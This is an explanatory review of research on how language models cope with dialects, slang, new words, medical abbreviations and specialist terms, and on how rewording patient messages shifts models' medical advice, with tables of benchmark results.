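A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Pan and colleagues found that rewriting the BoolQ questions in dialect raised their average perplexity from 399 to 803 for African American English, 2,168 for Indian English and 5,110 for Singapore English.

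Perplexity is only a rough guide to how much a dialect will affect a model's answers. Singapore English had the highest perplexity and also caused the largest accuracy losses. But Indian English had far higher perplexity than African American English, and GPT-4o-mini's net losses on BoolQ were almost the same for both (2.3 and 1.9 points).

### Reasoning and explanations

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite questions in African American English and found much larger losses on MMLU. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82% to 75% in science and technology, from 85% to 71% in social science, and from 80% to 69% in the humanities. On a separate set of logic problems, it fell only from 64% to 62%. The other six models also did worse on the rewritten questions in every subject.

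Some of this loss may come from the rewriting. "Which of the following statements about a remote procedure call is true?" became "Which one 'bout remote procedure call hold weight?", which no longer clearly asks for a true statement. Zhou and colleagues had a model translate 100 rewritten questions back into standard English and judged that 93.7% still meant the same as the original. Translating back can introduce errors or repair them, so this check isn't decisive.

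Missing information can't explain the whole gap. When the researchers used a prompt that described the model as an experienced educator and told it to recognise different varieties of English, GPT-4's accuracy on the rewritten questions rose from 71.8% to 78.8%, and its gap between the two versions shrank from 10.7 points to 4.8. The questions hadn't changed, so they must already have contained the information needed for the extra correct answers.

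Zhou and colleagues also compared the models' explanations, which the instructions said should always be in standard English. All seven models wrote simpler explanations for the dialect questions, as measured by a readability score based on word and sentence length. The researchers treat this as a possible sign of bias, but a simpler explanation isn't necessarily worse, and the models may partly have been repeating the plainer words of the questions. More worryingly, the models' answers varied more across ten attempts at the same question when it was written in dialect.

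### Rewriting by people who speak the dialect

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, maths, logic and planning. These are the percentages of problems that some of the models solved:

| Model | Standard English | African American English |
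|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3 | 59.9 |

Most of GPT-4o's loss came from the 240 planning problems, where its score fell from 78% to 31%. When prompted to reason step by step, it solved 66% of the same rewritten problems, so most of them were solvable as written and the model had failed to work them out.

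Lin and colleagues then compared the human dialect rewrites with artificial typos and with rewrites made by applying grammatical rules. They added typos to the standard problems until the text was as hard for the models to predict as the dialect version. The two larger models in this test did worse on the dialect than on the typos. The rule-based rewrites also hurt performance less than the human ones, even when the researchers applied as many rules as they could.

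The larger loss may partly reflect more realistic dialect, since speakers changed whole phrases as well as grammar, for example by writing "wrap it up" where the original said to encode an answer. In another case, GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function" as a general remark and missed the instruction about what to call the function. But freer rewriting can also make a problem less precise, so some of the loss may also come from vaguer questions. Other people checked that the essential information had survived, but nobody tested how many of the rewritten problems speakers of the dialect could solve.

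Synthetic dialect generated by rules can understate the effect of real dialect, because it leaves out vocabulary and phrasing, or overstate it, because it includes sentences that no speaker would use. A language model writes more fluent dialect but may change the meaning. GPT-4's MMLU score fell by about 11 points with dialect written by a model, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by about 2 with dialect generated by rules. The method of rewriting probably explains much of that difference.

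### Newer models and a language other than English

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, repeated the reasoning test on a modified version of Lin and colleagues' problems. All the model families did worse in African American English, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To test whether the tokeniser caused the gap, Yang also made nine open models read every prompt one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so awkward splitting of dialect words doesn't seem to be the main cause. But the models were trained on ordinary tokens, so this doesn't show how a model trained on characters would do.

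In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had people from six regions rewrite 400 items in their own dialects, which gave 2,400 versions. The tasks were emotion recognition, natural language inference and two kinds of question answering. Ten models scored an average of 2.8 points lower on the dialect versions. The northern dialect, which is close to the written standard, raised scores by 0.4 points, while the dialects of two central regions lowered them by 4.7 and 6.2.

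These two central dialects also had the highest perplexity under a small language model, so in this case perplexity predicted which dialects would cause the most trouble. Some individual scores fell much further than the averages. On questions about a passage, Mistral 7B's score fell from 54.3 to 30.5 in one central dialect, while GPT-4o's rose from 83.2 to 86.2. Across all tasks and dialects, GPT-4o lost only about one point.

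Even human rewriters sometimes changed the meaning. Reviewers judged that 72.1% of the Vietnamese rewrites fully kept it, 21.4% partly kept it and 6.5% did not. The final review may have fixed some of these problems, but changes in meaning could still account for much of the average loss, which was only 2.8 points. They are less likely to explain Mistral's 24-point loss, since GPT-4o did well on the same questions.

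### The best detector used the dialect least

The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) contains transcribed interviews, so its sentences show how people speak and were not rewritten for a test. De Timmerman and colleagues tested models on 100 five-turn segments from it. They used only interviews in which the interviewer was African American and knew the speaker well, because people may shift towards standard English with strangers.

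The models had to say whether each segment contained any of five features: habitual "be", negative concord, a missing form of "be", a missing "-s" on a verb, and "is" or "was" with a plural subject. The table shows their average scores with prompts that the models had written for themselves, alongside a BERT classifier trained on CORAAL:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
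| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| BERT classifier | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Without reasoning, Gemini found most of the features but also reported many that weren't there. Reasoning mainly removed these false alarms. The test was small, since each feature occurred in only 11 to 30 segments. A single linguist labelled the segments, with no dialect speaker involved.

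De Timmerman and colleagues then asked the models to write the next turn of each conversation, 50 times per segment. The prompt summarised what the speaker was about to say and didn't mention dialect. The BERT classifier found at least one of the five features in 14% of the real next turns. The figure was 7.5% for GPT-4.1 mini, 7.1% for Gemini without reasoning and 5.0% for Gemini with reasoning, which was the best at recognising the dialect.

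The human figure is based on only 100 turns, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 22%. If the summaries were in standard English, like the example in the paper, they may also have influenced the models. More dialect isn't always better; in a 2025 study cited by De Timmerman and colleagues, speakers of African American English rated chatbots less favourably when the replies contained more features of the dialect.

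### Models that "correct" African American English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters for a similar preference. The researchers collected 17,479 tweets in African American English and had Gemini translate them into standard English. They split each tweet and its translation into a beginning and a continuation, and compared how the models rated the two continuations. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

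All six models assigned a higher probability to the standard continuation than to the dialect one, even when the text began in dialect. The results were more mixed when the models had to choose between the two. After a dialect beginning, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation 60% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 chose each about half the time, and Gemma-3 chose the dialect one 63% of the time.

"Correct" is slightly too strong, because the models chose between continuations and didn't edit anyone's text. The perplexity results may also exaggerate the preference for standard English. People wrote the dialect continuations, but a language model wrote the standard ones, and machine-written text tends to be easier for models to predict. Standard English tweets written by people would make a fairer comparison.

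To find out which features triggered the preference, the researchers calculated two scores for each pair:

b(standard) = log P(standard continuation | standard beginning) − log P(dialect continuation | standard beginning)

b(dialect) = log P(dialect continuation | dialect beginning) − log P(standard continuation | dialect beginning)

The bias is the average of b(standard) − b(dialect). It is zero if a model favours the matching continuation equally strongly in both varieties, and positive if it does so more strongly in standard English. The bias was positive for every group of features in all six models, and always highest for the group that included negative concord, such as "ain't nobody". Forms such as "she done finished" also had a fairly strong effect, while the groups that included habitual "be" and "finna" had weaker effects.

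### Steering a model towards the dialect

The same paper reduced the bias with activation steering, which changes the vectors inside a model as it runs but leaves its weights alone. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on 7,000 pairs of dialect and standard texts. At each layer, subtract the standard text's vector from the dialect text's vector. The average difference, scaled to a length of 1, is the "dialect direction".
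2. Add random noise to the vectors of the dialect words, then restore the clean vectors in one layer at a time. Keep the four layers where this does most to move the model's preference towards the dialect.
3. Whenever the model runs, change every token's vector in those four layers:

new vector = old vector + β × w × dialect direction

Here w is larger for layers that had more effect in the second step, and β sets the overall strength. The table shows how often each model chose the dialect continuation after a dialect beginning, on 2,000 new pairs. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on matching continuations.

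| Model | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering raised the scores by 18 to 24 points, about twice as much as fine-tuning. But a random choice would score 50%, so the steered models still chose standard English quite often. The unmodified Gemma-3 also scored 20 points lower than in the earlier test, which suggests that these percentages depend heavily on the sample of tweets.

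The side effects were mostly small. When a sentence began in standard English, the models chose the standard continuation about as often as before, and their scores on MMLU and school maths changed by no more than 2.5 points. Prediction error on standard English rose by less than 5% for five of the models, but by 19% for Phi-3.

Steering also made the models interpret the tweets more consistently. Phi-4 gave a tweet and its standard version the same sentiment label (positive, negative or neutral) 74% of the time without steering and 86% with it.

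Three native speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%. They also judged the unsteered text to be exaggerated more often (35% against 5%). All three were on the research team, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### Writing a dialect on request

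Asking a model to write in a dialect doesn't ensure that it will use the grammar as speakers do. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models for interviews in the style of CORAAL and compared them with the real ones. The figures are uses per 10,000 sentences:

| Feature | People | Gemma | Llama | GPT-4o-mini |
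|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
| Negative concord | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |

Gemma and Llama used "ain't", probably the dialect's best-known feature, much more often than the speakers did, but used negative concord less than half as often. GPT-4o-mini hardly used either. It was prompted to play an African American speaker but not explicitly to use dialect. The models also filled many of the interviews with stereotyped stories of poverty and gangs.

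Larger models seem to write dialect better. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that scores rose with model size, but it warns that the language model it used as a judge lacked knowledge of dialects and often made mistakes.

Training can make a model's output more recognisably dialectal. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on text from 18 varieties of English, then fine-tuned them on answers that Multi-VALUE had rewritten in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. When people compared the fine-tuned Llama's replies with those of the ordinary version, they judged the fine-tuned replies more dialectal in 84% of cases for Indian English, 87% for Northern British English and 48% for Australian English, excluding ties.

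Painter and colleagues tried three methods for the final stage of training, two of which rewarded the models mainly for using many dialect features. This stage hardly changed the models' scores on tests of understanding dialect, but it visibly changed how they wrote, so learning to write a dialect better and learning to understand it better are partly separate problems.

GRPO produced the most dialect features as counted by the reward, but judges who compared the three methods directly found its replies the least dialectal. A model can earn this kind of reward with sentences such as "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating", which contains a listed feature of Indian English but may not sound like anyone in particular. Only two people judged each variety, using replies to 25 prompts, so the ranking of the methods is tentative.

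## Slang, new words and specialist vocabulary

A reader can correct "fone" to "phone", but "doomscrolling", which means spending too much time reading bad news online, is already spelled correctly. To understand such a word, a model must have learned its meaning in training or be able to infer it from context. If it can do neither, a wrong answer is weak evidence about how well it reads informal writing, because a person who had never seen the word wouldn't understand it either.

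### Four cases

| Case | Example | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Old slang | "That jacket is blazing" | "Blazing" means excellent in American slang, but expresses anger in British slang |
| Newly coined word | "doomscrolling" | A model trained before the word spread has no stored meaning for it |
| Old word with a new sense | "ice", for a petrol or diesel car that takes an electric car's charging space | The model has a stored meaning, but it is the wrong one |
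| Abbreviation that depends on the field | "PAC" | In a hospital it can stand for post-anaesthesia care or for the system that archives scans |

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024) use "blazing" as an example in *Toward Informal Language Processing*, and Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) use "doomscrolling" and "ice" in *NEO-BENCH*. Both meanings of "PAC" appear in *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), a study of how language models learn clinical information.

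A new coinage becomes old slang after a few years, as "drop" for "release" already has. For a language model, whether a word counts as new depends on the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends.

### The tests of 2024

Sun and colleagues tested whether models could spot slang in sentences from the subtitles of 100 British and American films. GPT-4, given only instructions, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa both had an F1 of about 84 at deciding whether a sentence contained slang. At marking the slang word itself, RoBERTa scored 71 and GPT-4 scored 64, partly because the GPT models often didn't follow the labelling format. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on the same examples as RoBERTa, beat both models, scoring 90 on the first task and about 78 on the second.

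People don't fully agree on what counts as slang. Three annotators read each subtitle sentence, and at least two of them marked exactly the same term in only 2,256 of the 7,488 sentences with slang. Spotting slang is easier than understanding it, because an unusual word in an unusual place is often a sufficient clue.

*NEO-BENCH* tested understanding more directly, with 2,505 English words and phrases that spread between about 2020 and 2023. In one experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation programs translated 100 sentences, each containing a new word, into Chinese and got between 34% and 47% right. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the new word with a common one that also made sense there, the systems got 67% to 73% right.

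The replacements weren't synonyms, so some of the new sentences may have been easier to translate. GPT-4 also gave good translations for only 53% of the 64 words it handled correctly in three other tests. Chinese may have no equivalent for a new English word, so the translator has to paraphrase it. A human translator used a phrase meaning "scrolling through negative news" for "doomscrolling", while one system produced something close to "rolling doom".

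Programs that rate translations often missed such mistakes. The best of those tested correlated with human judgement at 0.49 on these sentences, compared with 0.63 in a standard evaluation. Automatic scores for translated social-media posts may therefore fail to reflect some errors with new words.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested in *SLANG* whether models could work out a phrase's meaning from an example of its use. They took 7,220 entries added after January 2022 to Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, and removed unpopular, offensive and already familiar ones, which left 408. For a second version of the test, they kept each phrase but gave it an invented meaning, and GPT-4 wrote new example sentences to match. A model can't have learned these meanings in training, and the usual sense of the words may mislead it.

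The table shows the percentage of meanings that models explained correctly when asked directly, when told to reason step by step, and with a method called Focus:

| Model | Real meanings: direct / step by step / Focus | Invented meanings: direct / step by step / Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.1 / 68.5 / 76.0 | 20.0 / 56.2 / 77.5 |
| GPT-4 | 47.2 / 79.3 / 88.2 | 21.0 / 62.6 / 84.9 |
| Claude 3 | 51.4 / 81.2 / 89.7 | 23.1 / 64.7 / 86.8 |

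Focus starts with the direct question. It then hides the phrase and has the model suggest what would fit in the gap, changes other details in the sentence, and finally has the model combine its answers. Hiding the phrase stops its literal meaning from influencing the guess, which is probably why the method worked almost as well with invented meanings as with real ones. Invented meanings cut accuracy by more than half when the model was only asked directly.

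The gains may be overstated. A program marked an answer correct if its wording was similar enough to a reference definition, and the direct answers seem to have been short, so the program may have rejected some good ones. The invented examples may also reveal more about a term's meaning than ordinary usage does, because GPT-4 wrote them from the definitions.

### How a benchmark of new words ages

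A test of new words gets easier as newer models train on text that contains them. By 2026, the words in *NEO-BENCH* had been in use for at least three years, and news articles had explained many of them. A model that defines "doomscrolling" today probably learned the meaning in training, whereas a model from 2019 would have had to infer it. Zheng and colleagues expected this and planned to update their list.

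Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) show the effect in *KoAGE*. They collected 4,271 Korean neologisms, dated each one by its earliest known use, and asked models to define those from 2020 or later. GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023, correctly defined 12% of 344 words that Korean reference works date to 2023. GPT-5, with a cutoff in September 2024, defined 40% of the same words, and GPT-5.6 sol, with a cutoff in February 2026, defined 46%. Newer models are also better in general, so exposure to the words may not explain the whole increase.

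One remedy is to replace the words every year. For *NewTerm*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) selected 300 terms a year whose meanings were hard to guess from the update logs of three dictionaries, and used GPT-4 to write questions about them. Models lost more than 20% in accuracy when they didn't understand the new term in a question. A later training cutoff helped with only some of the terms. However, dictionaries are slow to add words, so a "new" entry may have been in web text for years.

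Kim and colleagues instead split the words into those from before and after each model's cutoff. This keeps old words useful for comparison but leaves few new ones for recent models. GPT-5.6 sol had only 82 words from after its cutoff, so its score has a margin of error of about eight points.

### Words coined after the cutoff

*KoAGE* tested 21 models in three ways. They defined a word on its own, defined it after reading one sentence that used it, and chose which of four expressions belonged in a gap. The first figure in each pair is the percentage correct for words from before the model's cutoff, and the second is for words from after it:

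| Model | Cutoff | Word alone | With one sentence | Filling the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 22.1 / 7.1 | 45.2 / 31.6 | 90.5 / 84.4 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 51.2 / 21.2 | 70.9 / 49.4 | 97.1 / 92.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 64.9 / 25.8 | 71.9 / 51.8 | 98.3 / 94.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 40.8 / 11.2 | 62.2 / 41.8 | 92.8 / 86.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | February 2026 | 57.5 / 19.5 | 70.0 / 41.5 | 97.8 / 100.0 |
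| Average of 13 commercial models | | 34.7 / 11.1 | 51.7 / 31.2 | 91.1 / 83.3 |

Even when a model could not define a word, it put the word in the right gap 86% of the time. It could often do so by ruling out the other three options, so the gap-filling scores greatly overstate the models' knowledge of new words, and other multiple-choice tests of new vocabulary can do the same.

Models can define a gradually smaller share of new words as their training cutoff approaches, so their vocabulary is less up to date than the cutoff suggests. Among words that Kim and colleagues found on the web, GPT-5.6 sol defined 69% of those from 2020, 57% from 2024, 42% from 2025 and 26% from 2026. Few people write about a word in its first months, so the training text may contain only a handful of examples. In an analysis of five models, each defined only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year.

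A word's structure also affects how well a model defines it. The Korean term for a sudden awkward silence is opaque: it takes one syllable from each of three words, and these parts give almost no hint of the meaning. Other terms are transparent because they join whole words that make the meaning nearly clear. GPT-5.6 sol defined more than 70% of the transparent single words from before its cutoff but under 40% of the opaque ones. A correct definition of a word from after the cutoff may therefore be a guess based on its parts.

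These results come from one language, and most of the reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Some models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, came out after the test. The language model that marked the answers agreed with a human expert on 91% of the definitions of words shown alone, but on only 72% of those written after reading a sentence.

Chinese slang is difficult for many models too. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to define 4,759 Chinese expressions without context. Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model, got 68% right and GPT-5.1 got 51%. The difference was larger for abbreviations made from the Latin spelling of Chinese words, such as "yyds" ("forever legendary"). Kimi got 77% of these right and GPT-5.1 got 47%. Kimi's training text probably contained more of this slang. The test doesn't separate expressions from before and after each model's training cutoff,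 so it can't show how much each model remembered and how much it inferred.

### What a sentence, a definition or a search adds

Kim and colleagues also let three models search the web. All the words in this comparison date from after the model's cutoff, and the figures are percentages of correct definitions:

| Model | Words | Word alone | One example sentence | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
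| GPT-5.6 sol | 53 | 23 | 42 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 11 | 42 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46 | 15 | 17 | 52 |

Search helped all three models much more than a single example sentence did. The smallest gain from a sentence was two points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is well within the margin of error. Of 46 words that were new to all three models, there were nine that none of them could define even with search, though an example sentence was enough for at least one model to define two of those nine.

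Some failures to infer a word's meaning from a single sentence probably happen because the sentence gives too little information. In "I spent the whole evening doomscrolling" (an invented example), the word could refer to dozens of activities, and a person who didn't know it might guess wrongly. "I was doomscrolling and every headline made me feel worse" narrows the possibilities.

A fluent definition also doesn't show that a model has understood the word. In *KoNeoBench* (2026), another test of Korean neologisms, models given no example sentence could still write a definition that looked like a dictionary entry but had the wrong meaning. Adding example sentences improved the accuracy of the definitions much more than their style.

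Sometimes a model has learned what a slang term means but doesn't use that knowledge without a hint. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) asked models to define queer slang and found that they did worst when they saw only the term. They did better when the prompt said the term was slang, even though this didn't reveal its meaning. Example sentences also helped, but every model still scored below the human reference level.

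A model given a word's full definition may not use all the information in it. Kim and colleagues asked models how each Korean word had been formed, for example by joining two whole words or by blending parts of them. A definition raised the commercial models' average accuracy from 53.9% to 57.2% for words from before the cutoff, and from 48.5% to 59.3% for words from after it. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model keeps its earlier analysis of a familiar word. However, the two groups contain different words, and a model could use a word correctly without being able to explain how it was formed.

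### When the old meaning wins

A model can misinterpret an old word with a new sense without showing uncertainty. In *NEO-BENCH*, such words had the lowest rates of correct definitions and good translations, because models tended to give the most common meaning. Models can also take a new phrase literally. One described an "angel shot", with no sign of doubt, as a cocktail of whiskey and cream, but it is a code that customers use to tell a bartender they are in danger.

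Perplexity, the measure of surprise used in the dialect tests, is not a useful warning sign here either. Zheng and colleagues found that it was lowest for old words with new senses and highest for entirely new words. The tokeniser also splits entirely new words into shorter pieces, but it handles a familiar word the same way whatever the writer means by it.

Probability theory helps explain why the old sense is hard to displace:

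odds of new sense, given context = odds of new sense before reading × P(context | new sense) ÷ P(context | old sense)

As an invented example, suppose that "ice" has its new sense once in every 1,000 uses, and that the surrounding words are 200 times as likely with the new sense as with the old one. The old sense is still about five times as probable. If the sentence also mentions a charging point, and this multiplies the odds of the new sense by 20, the new sense becomes about four times as probable as the old one. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but its interpretation depends on the same balance between how common a sense is and how well it fits the context. If the new sense appeared after the model's training cutoff, the model has no learned odds for it and has to infer from the context that none of the meanings it learned fits.

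Models do seem able to detect when a word's usual meaning doesn't fit. The Chinese test by Zhao and colleagues includes 850 old words with new senses, such as "fish farming" for keeping several romantic prospects at once. GPT-5.1 correctly defined 55% of them without context, but when asked which of four sentences used the new sense, it was right 96% of the time. The other three sentences all used the ordinary sense, so the model could find the odd one out without identifying the new meaning.

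### Abbreviations in medical notes

Medical abbreviations cause a similar problem, except that several of the meanings may be long established. "SBP" can stand for systolic blood pressure or for spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, an infection in the abdomen. The number in "SBP 120" indicates blood pressure, while the treatment in "started antibiotics for SBP" indicates the infection. If a note contains only "hx of SBP" ("hx" means history), even a doctor might need the rest of the patient's record to tell which is meant.

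*Diagnosing our datasets* compared how often abbreviations occurred in training text with how well models expanded them. Frequency did not fully explain the results, since models did badly on some common abbreviations and well on some rare ones. Larger models were generally more accurate. For "PAC" meaning post-anaesthesia care, accuracy rose from 60% in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to 89% in one with 65 billion. These models date from 2023, so the figures are better evidence that size helps than of current error rates.

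### Finding specialist terms

Many medical and legal systems have to find terms in a document and sort them into specialist categories, a task called named-entity recognition. The two approaches compared here are a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples from the field and a much larger general model given only instructions or a few examples.

*PrionNER* (Dao, Ly and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of research abstracts about prion diseases, which are rare and fatal brain disorders. W2NER, a small model trained on 247 labelled abstracts, had an F1 of 81.9, well above the 71.4 that Gemma-4-31B, the best general model, reached with instructions alone. Two annotators who labelled the test abstracts independently agreed at an F1 of 81.8, so W2NER had little room left to improve. But every model did poorly on terms that were nested inside one another or split into separate parts, with a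 best F1 below 14.

The result was different for international law. *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026) labelled treaties, court cases, resolutions and other legal sources in 2,987 sentences. A fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa scored an F1 of 84.9. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.3 with definitions of the labels, and 87.3 with the definitions and five carefully chosen examples.

Claude Opus 4.6 had an advantage in this test because it had also drafted the labels. A human annotator reviewed the drafts and left 89.6% of the final labels unchanged, so the answer key may reflect some of Claude's tendencies. GPT-5.5 hadn't drafted any labels and still scored 86.1 with five examples. These leads over the small model are so narrow that it is safer to treat the results as a tie.

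The examples helped most with "soft law", meaning declarations and plans that don't bind states, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude Opus 4.6's F1 on this category rose from 17.5 to 70.8. The model already had a definition of the category, so it probably knew the words but not where the annotators drew the line. Much of what a small model learns from labelled text may be such conventions. Legal-BERT, which was pretrained on legal text, scored 82.0, below the larger, general-purpose XLM-RoBERTa, so legal pretraining did not make up for the other differences between the models.

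The largest gap is on the Japanese medical case reports mentioned earlier, where Han and colleagues' two fine-tuned BERT models had F1 scores of 83.6 and 84.1 on a lenient measure. The best language model given only instructions was MedGemma-27B, which specialises in medicine and scored 33.7. The far larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 26.5. The instruction-only runs had a tighter limit on answer length than the main fine-tuned runs, so some answers may have been cut short. The comparison also covers only models with downloadable weights, not the strongest commercial ones.

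These are the best F1 scores from the three studies, which use different texts and labels and are therefore comparable only within a row:

| Published | Text | Small model, fine-tuned | Large model, instructions only | Large model with more help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Prion disease abstracts (Dao and colleagues) | 81.9 | 71.4 | Not tested |
| September 2026 | International law (Skura and colleagues) | 84.9 | 79.3 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 87.3 with five examples |
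| November 2026 | Japanese case reports (Han and colleagues) | 84.1 | 33.7 | Above 84.1 after fine-tuning |

Fine-tuning large models has also worked on other biomedical text. *Enhancing Biomedical Named Entity Recognition via Multiple Programming Languages Instruction Tuning* (October 2026) trained a language model to write the entities it found as Python, C++ and Java code, then combined the three answers by vote. The method had the best results on two of three standard datasets, in a comparison that included BERT-based systems.

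Results that are only a year or two old can be a poor guide to current models. *Financial Named Entity Recognition* (January 2025) found that fine-tuned models beat general ones, which labelled "German car makers" as an organisation and missed the abbreviation "NYSE". *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction* (Vargas, González Coene and colleagues, June 2025) reported that a small LLaMA-2 model invented many entities when processing legal documents about traffic accidents, and far fewer after fine-tuning. But LLaMA-3 8B, a newer model, reached 76.6% accuracy without fine-tuning, about the same as a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 model nearly nine times its size.

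As of November 2026, a small model trained on the specialist field still outperforms a large model given only instructions, at least among open-weight models. In the legal test, a few well-chosen examples were enough for the large model to match the small one.

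## When wording changes the decision: patient messages and dialect speakers

A language model can interpret every word of a patient's message correctly and still give different advice depending on how the patient wrote it. Medical exam questions rarely reveal this problem because each has one fixed wording. In MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, researcher Abinitha Gourabathina says that developers often train and test models on such questions, even though the models are used for tasks such as judging how serious a case is.

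### Nine ways to rewrite a message

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered the style of about 200 patient messages and checked whether language models' advice changed. GPT-4 had written some of the messages as questions from imaginary cancer patients, along with short medical records. The others were real posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer health questions. The researchers left out cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically, such as ovarian cancer.

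The researchers made nine versions of each message and tried to keep the medical facts the same in all of them. Llama-3-8B, a small language model, wrote four versions, which swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the tone more colourful, or made it more uncertain. A simple script made the other five by adding typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or by putting everything in lower case or capitals.

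GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, then answered the messages. Llama-3-8B recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a test, referral or other medical resource. Clinicians provided reference answers for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation:

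extra changes = (changes between the original and altered message) − (changes between two runs of the original)

The table shows the results for self-management, meaning advice to manage at home, in percentage points:

| Alteration | Extra changes in either direction | Extra changes towards self-management | Extra wrong changes towards self-management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
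| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

### What "7 to 9 percent" means

The paper summarises the first column as an average increase of about 7 to 9%. MIT News describes this as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but the figure counts changes in both directions. It is also in percentage points, since it is one share subtracted from another. The paper puts the average increase in changes towards self-management at about 5 points, and in wrong changes of this kind at about 4. (The averages of the rows above are slightly lower, at 3.8 and 3.6.)

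Typos changed the advice about as often as most other alterations did, but changes towards self-management rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. Wrong changes towards self-management did rise by 1.8 points.

Colourful language had the largest effect on self-management advice, but when the researchers repeated the test with the models' random variation turned off, swapping the patient's gender did. The repeat is hard to interpret because its table lists a 24% rate of change even for unaltered messages.

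Altering the messages did not change the models' overall accuracy on these questions. Suppose an alteration makes a model wrongly tell 5 in 100 patients to stay home, but also stops it from sending 5 others to appointments they don't need. Its accuracy stays the same, although 5 patients now miss care they need. An accuracy score counts both errors equally, but a doctor would usually consider the first more serious.

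The researchers also report about 7% more errors for female than for male patients, but this figure applies only to messages with extra spaces. The 7% is probably in percentage points too, since the paper's charts show differences between the two groups' rates. The women and men had written about different medical problems, so the gap doesn't prove that the models treated women and men with the same problem differently.

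In a separate test, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exam material. Each of the seven alterations lowered accuracy by between 5 and 9 points. The drop was about the same when the models read a written case (7.5 points) as in the three formats based on conversation (6.9 to 7.6 points). The paper concludes that conversation makes the problem worse, but the change of task from advice to diagnosis seems to have mattered more.

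### Did the rewriting change the facts?

Some of the rewritten messages may have changed the facts. One patient originally wrote "I've developed a rash", and the uncertain version read "I think I've developed a rash". A doctor could reasonably treat the second as weaker evidence of a rash. In the colourful version, the patient asked whether the rash was "really" a side effect, which could suggest that the patient doubted it.

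The simplest alterations give the strongest evidence of a fault in the models. Putting a message in lower case or capitals, or adding extra spaces, doesn't add or remove any words and has little to do with how ill the patient is, yet these alterations changed self-management advice by an extra 5 to 6 points.

### Do doctors respond to tone too?

A patient who describes pain dramatically may be in more pain than one who describes it calmly, so a model that responds to tone isn't necessarily wrong. Comparing its decisions with those of people who have medical training is one way to check whether they are appropriate.

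Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared four models with 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. They concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students. Their measure was mutual information, which shows how much a decision about the original message helps to predict the decision about the altered one:

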